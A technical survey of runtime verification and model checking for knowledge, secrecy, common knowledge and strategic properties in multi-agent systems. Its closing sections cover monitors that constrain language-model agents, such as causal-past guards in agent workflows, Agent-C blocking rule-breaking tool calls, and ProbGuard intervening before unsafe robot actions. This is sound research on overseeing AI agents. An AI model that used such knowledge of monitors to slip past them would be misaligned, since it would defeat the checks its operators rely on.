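Suppose a tester has a black-box system, one with no reliable model. The tester's logs record everything, including faults that agent a cannot see. In one log, a fault occurs at step 3 and agent a sees p, p, p, p, r. Does agent a know at step 5 that a fault has occurred?

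If another log records a run in which a sees p, p, p, p, r and there is no fault, then K_a P e is false at step 5 of both runs. Later logs cannot change this, because the fault-free run remains possible. If instead the next thousand logs with these observations all contain a fault, a may still not know that there was one, since a later run with the same observations could be fault-free. A finite collection of runs can therefore refute a claim that an agent knows something, but can establish it only if the fact already follows from the agent's own observations.

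The refuting run must be one that the deployed system could have produced. A log from before a software update, or from a test rig that can fail in ways the deployed system cannot, does not show this. The logs must also line up step by step, because an observer with perfect recall counts the steps.

Bounded model checking has the same asymmetry, but it uses runs of up to k steps instead of logged runs. As with the copied models in the section on perfect recall, two further runs can refute K_b K_a p, but no finite number of runs can refute K_b ¬K_a p.

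Secrecy is harder still to monitor. A matching log without the secret event can show that the adversary did not learn the secret in one particular run. But opacity requires such a match for every run with the secret, and logs cannot settle that for the whole system. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved this kind of result for a large class of formulas that begin with ∀π. ∃π′. Their argument also works for opacity. Take any finite set of unfinished logs, extended to the same length. Two very different systems could have produced them:

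- In one system, every sequence of events is possible. Each run with the secret has a look-alike without it, so the system is opaque.
- In the other, the secret event occurs in every run at the step after the logs end. From then on, the adversary knows that it has occurred.

A monitor with only the logs cannot tell which system it is watching, so it has to report "undecided", however many logs it has.

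### Why assuming that every run is possible does not help

A temporal monitor with no model of the system assumes that any sequence of events is possible. If the monitor observes every event, this assumption can at worst leave it without a verdict. For requirements about knowledge, the same assumption can produce wrong verdicts.

If every sequence of events is possible and agent a cannot see the event e, then deleting every e from a run gives another possible run that looks the same to a. So K_a P e is false at every step of every run. If e were a fault, a monitor that assumed every sequence was possible would report at once that a never learns of it. If e were a secret, the monitor would report that the secret is safe, even in system S1, where the signal r reveals e.

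Treating the logged runs as the only possible ones causes the opposite error. The table shows what each assumption implies for a run of S1 in which the fault occurs at step 3 and r appears at step 5.

| Runs assumed to be possible | When a knows that a fault has occurred |
|---|---|
| Only this run | from step 3, as soon as it occurs |
| The runs of S1 | from step 5, when r appears |
| Every sequence of events | never |

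### Taking the missing runs from a partial model

Gray-box monitoring combines the observed runs with a partial or abstract model, which supplies the runs that did not happen. The model can be inexact as long as the engineer knows whether it adds impossible runs or omits real ones. Suppose it contains every real run and perhaps some impossible ones. If p is true in all the model's runs that look the same to agent a as the observed run, it is true in all such real runs too, so a verdict that a knows p is reliable. A verdict that a does not know p may be wrong, because the run in which p is false may be impossible. If the model contains only real runs but may omit some, a verdict that a does not know p is reliable, but a verdict that a knows p may be wrong. With one model of each kind, the monitor can report the reliable verdict from either, or "undecided" when neither gives one.

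The monitor can compute these verdicts from belief sets when the model is finite, but no algorithm can always find the exact verdict for a program that handles unlimited data. Stucki and colleagues therefore require only that a monitor be sound, meaning it may report "undecided" too often but never gives a wrong "true" or "false".

Their example is data minimisation, a principle in EU data protection law that limits what a system may learn about people. A program should collect only the data it uses. If its inputs come from separate sources, any two different values of one input must give different results for at least one choice of the other inputs. Otherwise the program doesn't need to tell those two values apart. If the inputs have infinitely many possible values, logs alone can neither confirm nor refute that a program meets this requirement. No algorithm can decide it from the source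 code for every program either.

Combining logs with code can still reveal violations. In one test program, the fee for a toll road depends on the number of passengers and the hour at which a car passes each of three stations, with one rate for the day and another for the night. In the first two log entries, cars pass the first station at hours 20 and 2. The monitor uses a solver to check whether any values of the other inputs would make the fees for these two hours differ. Both hours are at night, so none would, and the monitor reports that the program collects more detail than it needs.

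The monitor took 31 seconds to analyse the toll program's code and then 0.6 seconds to find a violation in a set of 100 random entries. When another program first removed the unnecessary detail from each input, checking 100 entries took 30 to 51 seconds and ended with "undecided". This monitor can only detect violations, so it could not have ended with "true".

### Common knowledge and sets of runs

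The chains of indistinguishable runs that rule out common knowledge can have any length, but a HyperLTL formula names a fixed number of runs. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*, therefore use a logic that can also quantify over sets of runs. In this logic, φ is common knowledge on a run π if there is a set X of runs such that:

- π is in X;
- if some agent cannot distinguish a run in X from another run of the system, that run is also in X;
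- φ is true on every run in X.

In their main example, agent 1 tries to send a message for one or more steps (s). The message then arrives (r), either at once or after one step of delay (d), and r stays true from then on. Agent 1 sees only s, and agent 2 sees only r. With four steps, the runs form this chain:

| Run | Who cannot distinguish it from the next run |
|---|---|
| s r r r | agent 1 |
| s d r r | agent 2 |
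| s s r r | agent 1 |
| s s d r | agent 2 |
| s s s r | agent 1 |
| s s s d | |

By the end of the first run, agent 1 knows that the message has arrived, because it has arrived in both runs that agent 1 considers possible. Its arrival is still not common knowledge, because the chain ends in a run where nothing has arrived. To show this for the first run, a monitor needs logs of all six runs, since a missing log would break the chain.

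Beutner and colleagues consider two settings. In the parallel setting, a fixed number b of runs unfold side by side. A formula can then replace each set of runs with at most b named runs, so existing HyperLTL monitors can check it. A verdict of "common knowledge" means only that the fact is common knowledge if no other runs were possible.

In the sequential setting, finished runs arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is monitorable here. Beutner and colleagues therefore concentrate on formulas for which new runs cannot overturn a verdict of one kind. A requirement for common knowledge is such a formula, because once the logs contain a chain that refutes it, more logs cannot remove the chain. Their tool, MoSo, works as follows:

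1. Before any run arrives, it uses the structure of the formula to determine which verdicts would be permanent. For common knowledge, only "violated" is.
2. It adds each new run to its collection.
3. For each run where the fact should be common knowledge, it builds the set X. It starts with that run and keeps adding logged runs that some agent cannot distinguish from a member, until there are none left to add.
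4. If the fact is false on some member of X, it reports a violation. Otherwise it waits for the next run.

Step 3 saves a lot of computation, since a collection of n runs has 2ⁿ subsets that could be X. MoSo also keeps each X for the next round, because new runs can only enlarge it.

On the message example, MoSo took 0.5 seconds for 35 runs of 20 steps, 18 seconds for 95 runs of 50 steps and 231 seconds for 155 runs of 80 steps. A second test used the muddy children puzzle, where each child can see whether the others are muddy but not whether it is muddy itself. The children make announcements in rounds. The requirement is that after a certain number of rounds, it is common knowledge which children are muddy, which is false if there are fewer rounds than children.

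With half as many rounds as children, rounded up, MoSo found a violation in 0.1 seconds for two children and 0.4 seconds for nine. When the formula allowed any set of runs instead of the set from step 3, checking took 1.1 seconds for three children and more than a minute for four. Beutner and colleagues point out that model checking with this kind of logic had handled only four children. This comparison favors the monitor, though, because a model checker is meant to decide the question for all runs, while MoSo can only refute common knowledge.

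With six children and no announcements, MoSo found a violation after about four runs on average. With five rounds, one too few for common knowledge, it needed an average of 127. So a tester who sees no violation in the first hundred runs has little reason to conclude that the children have common knowledge. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) studies the theory behind such monitors, in particular how hard their formulas are to check when the set of runs is finite.

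### Monitors that learn from silence

MoSo collects all the logs in one place. *Epistemic logic for verifying runtime verification communication protocols*, by Achilleos, Anastasiadi and colleagues, studies monitors that each watch a different run and have to communicate. In its example, p must have the same truth value in all the runs at every step. If every monitor sent its observations to all the others, four monitors would send 12 messages per step.

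A protocol that uses fewer messages arranges the monitors in a ring. Each monitor that sees p sends a message to its right-hand neighbour, and the others send nothing. If the runs differ on p, then somewhere on the ring a monitor that sees p is followed by one that does not, and the second monitor knows of the violation because it receives a message. Elsewhere, a monitor that does not see p is followed by one that does, and the second monitor knows of the violation because it receives no message. Four monitors send at most four messages per step, and each learns only about its left-hand neighbour's run.

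Achilleos and colleagues prove this with the ordinary rules for knowledge. If p is false on the left-hand neighbour's run, a monitor does not know that p is true there, and it knows that it does not know. It also knows that under the protocol it would have received a message if p were true, so it can conclude that p is false. This reasoning requires reliable message delivery, since a monitor that sees p would mistake a lost message for a violation. The proof covers one requirement and one protocol, a single round at a time, and the researchers have not yet found a way to generate such protocols automatically.

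### Knowing why something happened

An explanation also depends on runs that did not happen, since someone who knows why an application failed knows what would have made it succeed. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, express this in a logic that combines knowledge and time with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would or might have happened if something had been different. They write φ ◇→_a ψ for "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true". This holds if ψ is true in at least one of the runs most similar to the actual one among those where φ is true. The subscript a identifies the agent, since each agent can have its own measure of similarity.

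In their example, a recruiter chooses a preferred field (accounting, sales or IT) and gender in each round. At the same time, an applicant a applies with one of each. The applicant gets an offer if both match. One explainability requirement is

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer)),

where ⋁ means "for at least one pair of attributes α and β of the applicant". Whenever there is no offer, the applicant must know a specific pair of attributes that would have led to one.

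Suppose a woman applies for IT and the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If the system reveals the recruiter's preference after the decision, the applicant knows that applying for sales would have worked. If it keeps the preference hidden, she also has to consider a run in which the recruiter wanted an accountant and applying for sales would have failed. No pair of attributes works in every run she considers possible, so the system violates the requirement. She knows only that she should have done something differently, and Finkbeiner and Siber define a weaker requirement for this case. The applicant has the same power to get an offer in both systems, because the first reveals the preference too late for her to use it.

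The similarity measure can exclude explanations that are no use to the applicant. If it rules out runs in which she has a different gender, the first system also violates the requirement, because she cannot get an offer when the recruiter wants a man.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking for this logic is decidable when the model is finite. Their method's running time can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of knowledge and counterfactual operators, but model checking knowledge and time can already take this long without counterfactuals. The method also needs a complete model. Logs are even less useful here than for ordinary knowledge, because a run observed later may be more similar to the actual run than any seen so far, and so change which counterfactuals are true.

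## Joining design-time proofs to runtime checks, from 2018

A model checker's verdict applies only to its model, and the deployed system may do things the model leaves out. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) makes this limit explicit by attaching an assumption to every verification result. The assumption restricts what is unknown about the system, such as its possible states. A result of "true" means that every run that meets the assumption has the required property, but other runs may not.

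### A valid proof and a system that leaks

Suppose an office has software that handles confidential complaints. At step 1, a complaint may arrive (the secret event s), and a complaints agent then passes it to an investigator agent. An outsider a has perfect recall but sees only a status line, which shows q (quiet) or w (working) at every step after the first.

In the engineers' model, the status line can show any series of q's and w's, whether or not a complaint arrived. For every run with a complaint, some run without one therefore looks the same to agent a, so the proof that the model satisfies G ¬K_a P s is correct.

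But the model omits one message path. When the investigator receives a complaint, it books a meeting room at step 3, and the outsider learns of the booking. No one books a room at step 3 otherwise, so from then on the outsider knows that a complaint has arrived.

A knowledge monitor built from the same model would not raise an alarm, because the secret is kept in every run of the model, so the monitor reports "true" from the start. The separate check for an empty belief set may still reveal a mismatch, depending on how the information spreads.

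| How the outsider learns of the booking at step 3 | What the monitor records | Belief set in the model | Mismatch detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status line shows a new symbol, b | b | empty | yes |
| The status line shows w, which really appears at step 3 only after a complaint | w | complaint, no complaint | no |
| A shared calendar shows the booking, and the monitor does not read the calendar | q | complaint, no complaint | no |

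In the second case, the observed run is also a run of the model. The model's mistake is that it allows a different run, with w at step 3 and no complaint, which the real system cannot produce. No record of a single run can reveal this. As in gray-box monitoring, a verdict that agent a does not know something is reliable only if the model contains no impossible runs.

Fault detection can go wrong when the model leaves out real runs. In system S1, the signal r appears only after a fault. If the real sensor gets stuck on r without a fault, the observations will again fit the model, and the monitor will report that the operator knows of a fault that never happened.

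### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions directly. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, use one description of the environment for both the proof and the monitor:

1. Describe the sequences of events that the environment may produce. The researchers write this description as a trace expression, a kind of formula for sets of event sequences.
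2. Generate an environment from the description, and use a model checker to verify the agent in it.
3. If the agent passes, generate a monitor from the same description and run it with the deployed system.
4. If an event does not fit the description, report that the proof no longer covers this run.

Their examples, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published as a data collection, are two cruise-control agents with trace expressions that constrain their environments. Suppose a proof assumes that the car slows down whenever the agent brakes. On an icy road, the monitor would detect a braking command with no drop in speed and report a violation. The car may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it will stay safe.

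*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses trace expressions instead of linear temporal logic because trace expressions can describe more kinds of sequence. For example, they can require any number of nested requests to receive matching replies, which linear temporal logic cannot express.

An assumption stricter than the proof needs will cause unnecessary alarms, so *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest sufficient assumption. It considers systems in which a neural network estimates the surroundings from sensor data, and engineers can model everything except the network and its sensors. They first check that the rest of the system is safe if every estimate is correct. An algorithm then finds which behaviours of the network would still guarantee safety. Nobody can prove that the network always behaves in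 one of these ways, but a monitor can check its estimates as they arrive.

The proof for the complaints system assumes that the status line does not depend on whether a complaint arrived. This assumption is about how different runs compare, so a monitor cannot test it on one run. Engineers can replace it with a rule that the complaints agent and the investigator may send messages only to each other. A monitor that reads all their outgoing messages would detect the booking request in all three cases in the table. The monitor must check each message before releasing it, because an outsider with perfect recall does not forget a leaked secret. It would also miss leaks through channels it does not read, such as another program that reads the investigator's files.

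### RV4JaCa, a monitor for messages

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) adds a message monitor to JaCaMo, a framework for programming multi-agent systems. One component records every message between agents, including its sender, receiver, type and content. Another sends these records to an external monitor, which checks them against a protocol. If a message breaks the protocol, RV4JaCa can inform a special agent, which warns the agents involved so that they can recover.

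The researchers tried it on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A human operator talks to an assistant agent through a chatbot, and other agents check or improve the operator's plans. The monitor checked two rules:

- After the operator asks for a check of a bed plan and receives a result, the operator must respond to it before changing the subject. For example, the operator can accept the plan, decline it or ask for a better one.
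- After one agent asks another a question, the next message must be the answer. As written, this rule also forbids two other agents from starting a conversation in between.

Neither rule involves knowledge, and Engelmann and colleagues leave checking the agents' "state of mind" to future work. The agents have belief bases, but these are lists of statements that can be false, so they don't record what the agents know.

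Messages still provide evidence about knowledge. If the assistant receives a result from an agent that never sends wrong results, it knows the result. This conclusion depends on a model of the sender as well as the log. For secrecy, RV4JaCa could check that no agent sends an outsider a message about a complaint, but it could not check whether the outsider can infer that there is one. It would also miss the booking on the shared calendar if the investigator made it directly in the calendar, because the recorder logs only messages.

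### What a group of agents can bring about

Some requirements concern what agents can achieve together, such as whether two rescue robots can reach a victim whatever the other robots do. Such requirements can be written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), where ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in group Γ have a strategy that guarantees φ. A strategy specifies what an agent does after each history. An agent with imperfect information must act the same way after histories it cannot tell apart.

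If every agent can see the whole state, checking ATL takes time polynomial in the size of an explicitly listed model. If agents have imperfect information and no memory, the problem is still decidable. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, determine its exact complexity when the input is a short program instead of a list of states, and correct an earlier result that was too low. With a program as input, any algorithm for this problem needs at least exponential time in the worst case.

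Dima and Țiplea proved in 2011 that the problem is undecidable with imperfect information and perfect recall. As with common knowledge, we can see why by simulating a Turing machine with configurations c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, this time in a game between a referee and two agents.

1. The referee sends each agent a number of ticks, then tells both to start. Agent 2 is always level with agent 1 or one tick ahead. Each agent sees only its own ticks.
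2. Each agent then writes out a configuration, one tape cell per step. An agent that received no ticks must write c₀.
3. If both received the same number of ticks, they must write the same configuration. If agent 2 received one more, it must write the successor of agent 1's configuration.
4. The agents lose if they break a rule or write a configuration in which the machine has stopped.

An agent that received i ticks does not know whether the other received the same number, so it has to write cᵢ to satisfy the rules in every case. The agents can therefore play forever without losing exactly when the machine never stops. The referee only has to track who is ahead and compare a few cells at a time, so a finite model can describe the game. An algorithm that could always decide whether the agents have a winning strategy would solve the halting problem.

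### Checking some parts and monitoring the rest

Hinrichs and colleagues suggested in 2014 to "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest", as Ferrando and Malvone (2021) recall in *Combine Model Checking and Runtime Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to strategic goals:

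1. Find parts of the model in which the agents can distinguish every state, so that model checking is decidable.
2. Make two versions of each part. In the negative version, any step out of the part leads to a state where no basic fact is true. In the positive version, it leads to a state where every basic fact is true. The system then stays there forever.
3. Use MCMAS to check the strategic subformulas on both versions. If a subformula is true at a state of the negative version, it is also true there in the full model. If it is false in the positive version, it is false in the full model.
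4. Replace each checked subformula with a new basic fact that records the result, and delete the remaining strategic operators. This leaves two ordinary temporal formulas, one for each version.
5. Monitor both formulas on a run of the system. Report "true" if the negative formula becomes true, "false" if the positive one becomes false, and "undecided" otherwise.

For example, suppose robot 1 has to open a door so that robot 2 can rescue a victim:

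⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ F(open ∧ ⟨⟨robot 2⟩⟩ F rescued).

If the robots can distinguish every state in the part of the model behind the door, the model checker may be able to show that robot 2 can always reach the victim from there. The procedure marks the states where this is true with a new fact, "reachable". The monitor then checks F(open ∧ reachable) and reports "true" when the door opens in one of those states.

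### What the verdict guarantees

This "true" verdict shows that all the robots together can achieve the goal, because they could repeat the actions they took in the observed run. Each robot remembers how many steps have passed, so it can follow a fixed list of actions even without seeing the whole state. But the verdict does not show that robot 1 can open the door alone, since robot 3 may have been holding the latch. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Give Me a Hand*, call this change of group the main limitation of their method. The method establishes the original formula only if the model checker verifies all of it in step 3.

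A verdict of "false" shows even less, only that the goal is not inevitable, because the observed run failed to achieve it. Ferrando and Malvone also state a theorem under which "false" would mean that even all the agents together cannot achieve the goal, but their proof does not support this. For example, if a robot can go through a left or a right door and its goal is to go left, the monitor correctly reports "false" for a run in which it goes right, even though it could have gone left.

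Both guarantees also assume that the observed run is a run of the model. If robot 3 held the latch in a way the model does not allow, the run would not show what the modelled robots can do.

Ferrando and Malvone tested their tool on randomly generated models, varying how many states the agents could not distinguish. They generated 10,000 models for each level of information, from perfect to none. The tool returned "true" or "false" in more than 80% of cases, with no relevant difference between the levels. Model checking took about 70% of the running time when information was nearly perfect, while monitoring took about 90% when there was none, because the tool had split the models into many small parts.

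The success rate counts every "true" or "false", so it does not measure how often the tool answered the original question about a particular group. The researchers found no collection of realistic models to test. The procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but a finished monitor does only constant work per event.

### When the observations are unreliable

Even with a correct model, a monitor can receive incorrect observations. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost data from drones can produce false readings. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study four kinds of noise: repeated readings, lost readings, neighbouring readings in the wrong order, and corrupted readings. They assume that any sequence of events is possible and that a single observer would see everything if there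 were no noise.

An ordinary monitor evaluates the sequence it receives as if the system had sent it. Ferguson and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if, whenever the received sequence produces it, the sent sequence would have produced it too. A property is immune to a kind of noise if all three verdicts are trustworthy under that noise. These definitions give the following results for three simple formulas.

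| Formula | Repeated readings | Lost readings | Wrong order | Corrupted readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F p | immune | "true" is trustworthy, "undecided" is not | immune | "true" may be wrong |
| G p | immune | "false" is trustworthy, "undecided" is not | immune | "false" may be wrong |
| X p | "true" and "false" may be wrong | "true" and "false" may be wrong | "true" and "false" may be wrong | "true" and "false" may be wrong |

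If a property is immune to one error of a given kind, it is immune to any number of them. Immunity to corruption is useless in practice because changing one reading at a time can turn any sequence into any other of the same length, so a monitor for an immune property gives the same verdict whatever it receives.

A limit on the number of corrupted readings makes monitoring possible again. If at most l readings are wrong, a monitor can establish that a signal occurred at least k times once it has received the signal k + l times. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough. For example, if up to two readings may be wrong, the monitor must receive the signal five times to establish that it occurred at least three times.

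The same reasoning shows how noise delays fault detection in S1. If up to l readings are wrong in a run, a fault-free run can appear to contain l r's, so the observer must receive l + 1 of them to detect a fault. Errors can also hide l real r's, so the observer may have to wait until the system has sent 2l + 1 of them, which happens 2l + 2 steps after the fault. With three possible errors, the deadline increases from two steps to eight.

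A second channel can help even if both are unreliable. Suppose one channel may swap one pair of neighbouring readings, another may corrupt one reading, and both report 10, 20, 30. The first two readings must be correct, because if the system had sent 20, 10, 30 or 10, 30, 20, the second channel would have had to corrupt two readings. The third may still be wrong, because the first channel could have swapped it with the fourth while the second channel corrupted it.

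Some monitors cannot distinguish certain facts from one another. For this case, Ferrando and Malvone describe a monitor with six verdicts, including one for a property that is undefined because information is missing. If this monitor reports "true" or "false", a monitor that could observe everything would report the same.

The framework of Ferguson and colleagues does not cover what one agent knows about another. To add noise to the belief-set method, an engineer must decide which channel the noise affects. If agent a's own observations are noisy, a's belief set must include every state that is possible after some combination of errors. If only the monitor's copy of those observations is noisy, a's knowledge stays the same, but the monitor may have to consider several possible belief sets for a.

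Noise on an agent's own channel can only reduce what the agent knows about basic facts. A proof that an operator will detect a fault should therefore allow for the worst noise the operator may face. A secrecy proof should assume that the adversary's channel is perfect, because an adversary with a better receiver than the proof assumed could learn the secret.

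## Checking language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Engineers now build multi-agent systems from language models that call tools and send each other messages. The methods described so far need a finite model of every agent, but a language model has no small one, because its next output depends on its whole context, the text it is working from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and room for 128,000 of them, the number of possible contexts has about 640,000 digits. Analysing the network itself is no easier. Language models are built on a type of network called a transformer, and *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that deciding whether even a simplified transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete.

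Engineers can instead model the workflow that determines who acts when, the messages, and the tools around the language model. They can also model a plan that the language model has written. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans into finite models and temporal formulas for an ordinary model checker. The checker's verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of cases with no usable translation. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged the plans directly. However, translation gives engineers a model they can inspect. Engineers need to inspect it because some of the finite models passed the check without fully matching the plan.

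### A merge decision with a failure in transit

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, May 2026) presents a logic for stating conditions on what an agent could have learned from messages. It adds the logic to ZipperGen, a Python framework that takes one workflow written for the whole system and derives a program for each agent. Each branch or loop in the workflow belongs to one agent, which evaluates a formula, called a guard, to decide which way to go.

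The main example is a code review. An Orchestrator sends a patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, and later proposes the merge to a Committer. The TestRunner may report that the patch passes and then find a failure in a further test. The table shows one possible order of events, leaving out the Security agent and the messages that assign the work.

| Order | Event | Actual test status | Latest status visible to the Committer |
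|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TestRunner starts on the patch | pending | none |
| 2 | The required tests pass | passed | none |
| 3 | TestRunner sends the result | passed | none |
| 4 | Committer receives the result | passed | passed |
| 5 | Committer receives the merge proposal | passed | passed |
| 6 | TestRunner finds a failure | failed | passed |
| 7 | TestRunner sends an update | failed | passed |
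| 8 | Committer decides | failed | passed |
| 9 | Committer receives the update | failed | failed |

A monitor with a central log of all events would detect the failure before the decision and block the merge. The Committer has no such log. Bollig's rule permits merging from the moment a pass becomes visible until a later failure does, so the Committer's guard is true at step 8 and it merges a faulty patch. Asking the TestRunner for a fresh report would not fully remove the risk, because another test could fail while the report was in transit. To remove it, the workflow would have to make the TestRunner finish all its tests before the Committer decides.

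### Reading another agent's latest visible event

An event is in the causal past of another if information could have travelled from the first to the second. This happens when both belong to the same agent and the first came earlier, when the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or when a chain of such steps connects them. Every event is also in its own causal past.

The formula @A(φ) is true at an event if φ is true at the latest event of agent A in its causal past. The term @A.x stands for the value of variable x there. Two further operators look back along one agent's own history:

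- Y φ means that φ was true at the agent's previous event.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") means that ψ was true at some event up to now and φ has been true at every event after it.

The Committer may merge if all four parts of this guard are true:

- @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
- @Security.candidate = candidate
- @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
- @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

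The first two parts require both reviews to concern the patch in the current proposal. The third requires a visible pass with no visible failure after it. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new patch, so a pass for the previous patch does not count. The fourth part sets the same requirement for the security review.

If no event of A is visible, @A(φ) is false for every φ, so programmers have to be careful with negation. The formula ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) is true when no TestRunner event is visible to the Committer, so using it as the guard would let an untested patch through. The guard above avoids this by requiring a pass.

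The position of S also matters. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows, three times each. In one, the last agent in a chain had to determine whether a pass was still valid after three status updates by the first agent. In one run of this task, the coding agent initially placed S outside the @ operator. The guard then checked the last agent's past events instead of the first agent's, so it could miss statuses that had already changed by the time a message arrived. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake, and all six final workflows were correct.

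### Vector clocks and the update rule

To evaluate a guard, an agent has to know which events are in its causal past. Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one number for every agent in the system. The number for agent B is how many of B's events are in the causal past. Next to it, the agent stores a row for the latest of those events, containing the truth value of every part of every guard and any variables that guards read from B.

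At each event, agent A does the following:

1. If the event is the arrival of a message, A compares the clock in the message with its own. Wherever the message has a higher number for some agent, A copies that number and the row that goes with it.
2. A saves the truth values from its own previous event, adds one to its own number and updates its variables.
3. A evaluates all parts of the guards, starting with the shortest. It reads @B(φ) from B's row. It makes φ S ψ true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at A's previous event.
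4. If the event sends a message, A attaches its clock and all its rows.

In the code review, the TestRunner's first message carries the number 3 for the TestRunner, because sending it is the TestRunner's third event. The Committer has 0 for the TestRunner, so it copies the row, which records a pass. The update in transit carries the number 5. If the two messages arrived in the wrong order, the Committer would keep the row for event 5, since 3 is lower. The method also works when another agent relays the information, because every message carries rows for all the agents its sender has heard from.

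Bollig proves that the monitor is exact, meaning that after every event, the value it computes for a guard is the guard's truth value at that event. The proof is by induction over the events, and the main step concerns the arrival of a message. The receiver can now see the events of agent C that it could already see and those that the sender could see. Each set is an initial part of C's history, so the longer one contains the shorter, and the monitor is therefore correct to keep the larger number and its row.

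Bollig also formalized the definitions, the update rule and the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The Lean proof covers an abstract version of the monitor, not the finite tables and Python code that run in ZipperGen. The theorem assumes that all information travels in messages with the right data attached. If two agents share a file outside the framework, one can learn something from the other without any clock recording it.

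For the code-review guard with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The amount of data grows with the number of agents, and in a test with 16 conditions it rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents. The most demanding test had eight agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, and needed about 3 milliseconds and 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and sending the data. Bollig has not yet measured how many bad decisions such guards prevent in real workflows.

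### Why visible does not mean known

When a guard is true, its owner in a sense knows that it is true. Suppose the Committer's local state includes its clock and rows. The monitor computes the guard from that state alone, so it gives the same answer at every point the Committer cannot distinguish from the actual one. By the theorem, the guard is true at all those points, which is the truth condition for K_a.

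At step 8, the Committer knows that the tests passed earlier and that it has received no report of a later failure. It does not know that the current status is "passed", because the status is "failed" and an agent can know only what is true. So @TestRunner(status = passed) does not mean "the Committer knows that the patch passes its tests".

An agent can also know more than its guards can express. If the TestRunner never tested a patch again after a pass, the Committer would know from a visible pass that the status was still "passed". This conclusion depends on all the runs the system could have, whereas Causal Past Logic formulas are evaluated on only one. Agents with a clock can also learn from a message that does not arrive, as the monitors in the ring protocol did. An outsider may therefore be able to infer a secret even when a guard correctly shows that no secret event is visible to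 them.

The monitor's own data can reveal a secret. In Bollig's other workflow test, the messages contained only a meaningless token, but the last agent in the chain correctly reported a coin toss because it read the outcome from the attached rows. An engineer who needs secrecy has to remove such data before a message leaves the trusted part of the system.

### Stopping a tool call before it runs

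Other recent monitors check agents' actions but not what another agent has been able to learn. Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), enforces rules about the order of tool calls. In a shop, for example, an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to check each call while the language model is still generating it. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different one. With commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities, it must regenerate larger pieces.

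With Agent-C, the share of runs that followed the rules on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C never executes a call that breaks a written rule, but the written rules may not cover everything they should. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so blocking calls did not reduce useful work.

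Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) designed *ProbGuard* to warn before an agent breaks a rule. For example, a household robot might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It estimates from recorded runs how often one combination of facts follows another, which gives a Markov chain. While the robot works, a model checker uses this chain to compute the probability that the robot will stay safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if the probability falls below a threshold.

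Without ProbGuard, a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. At a threshold of 0.9, the result depended on the type of intervention:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the language model and let it choose again | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the robot | 2.6% | 10.4% |

ProbGuard also predicted traffic violations by a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe run.

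The probabilities have no statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, but calculate that a guarantee would require at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household ones. The method also assumes that the next situation depends only on the current facts, so it can go wrong if an earlier event matters and the current facts don't reflect it.

### Combining evidence about place, time and text

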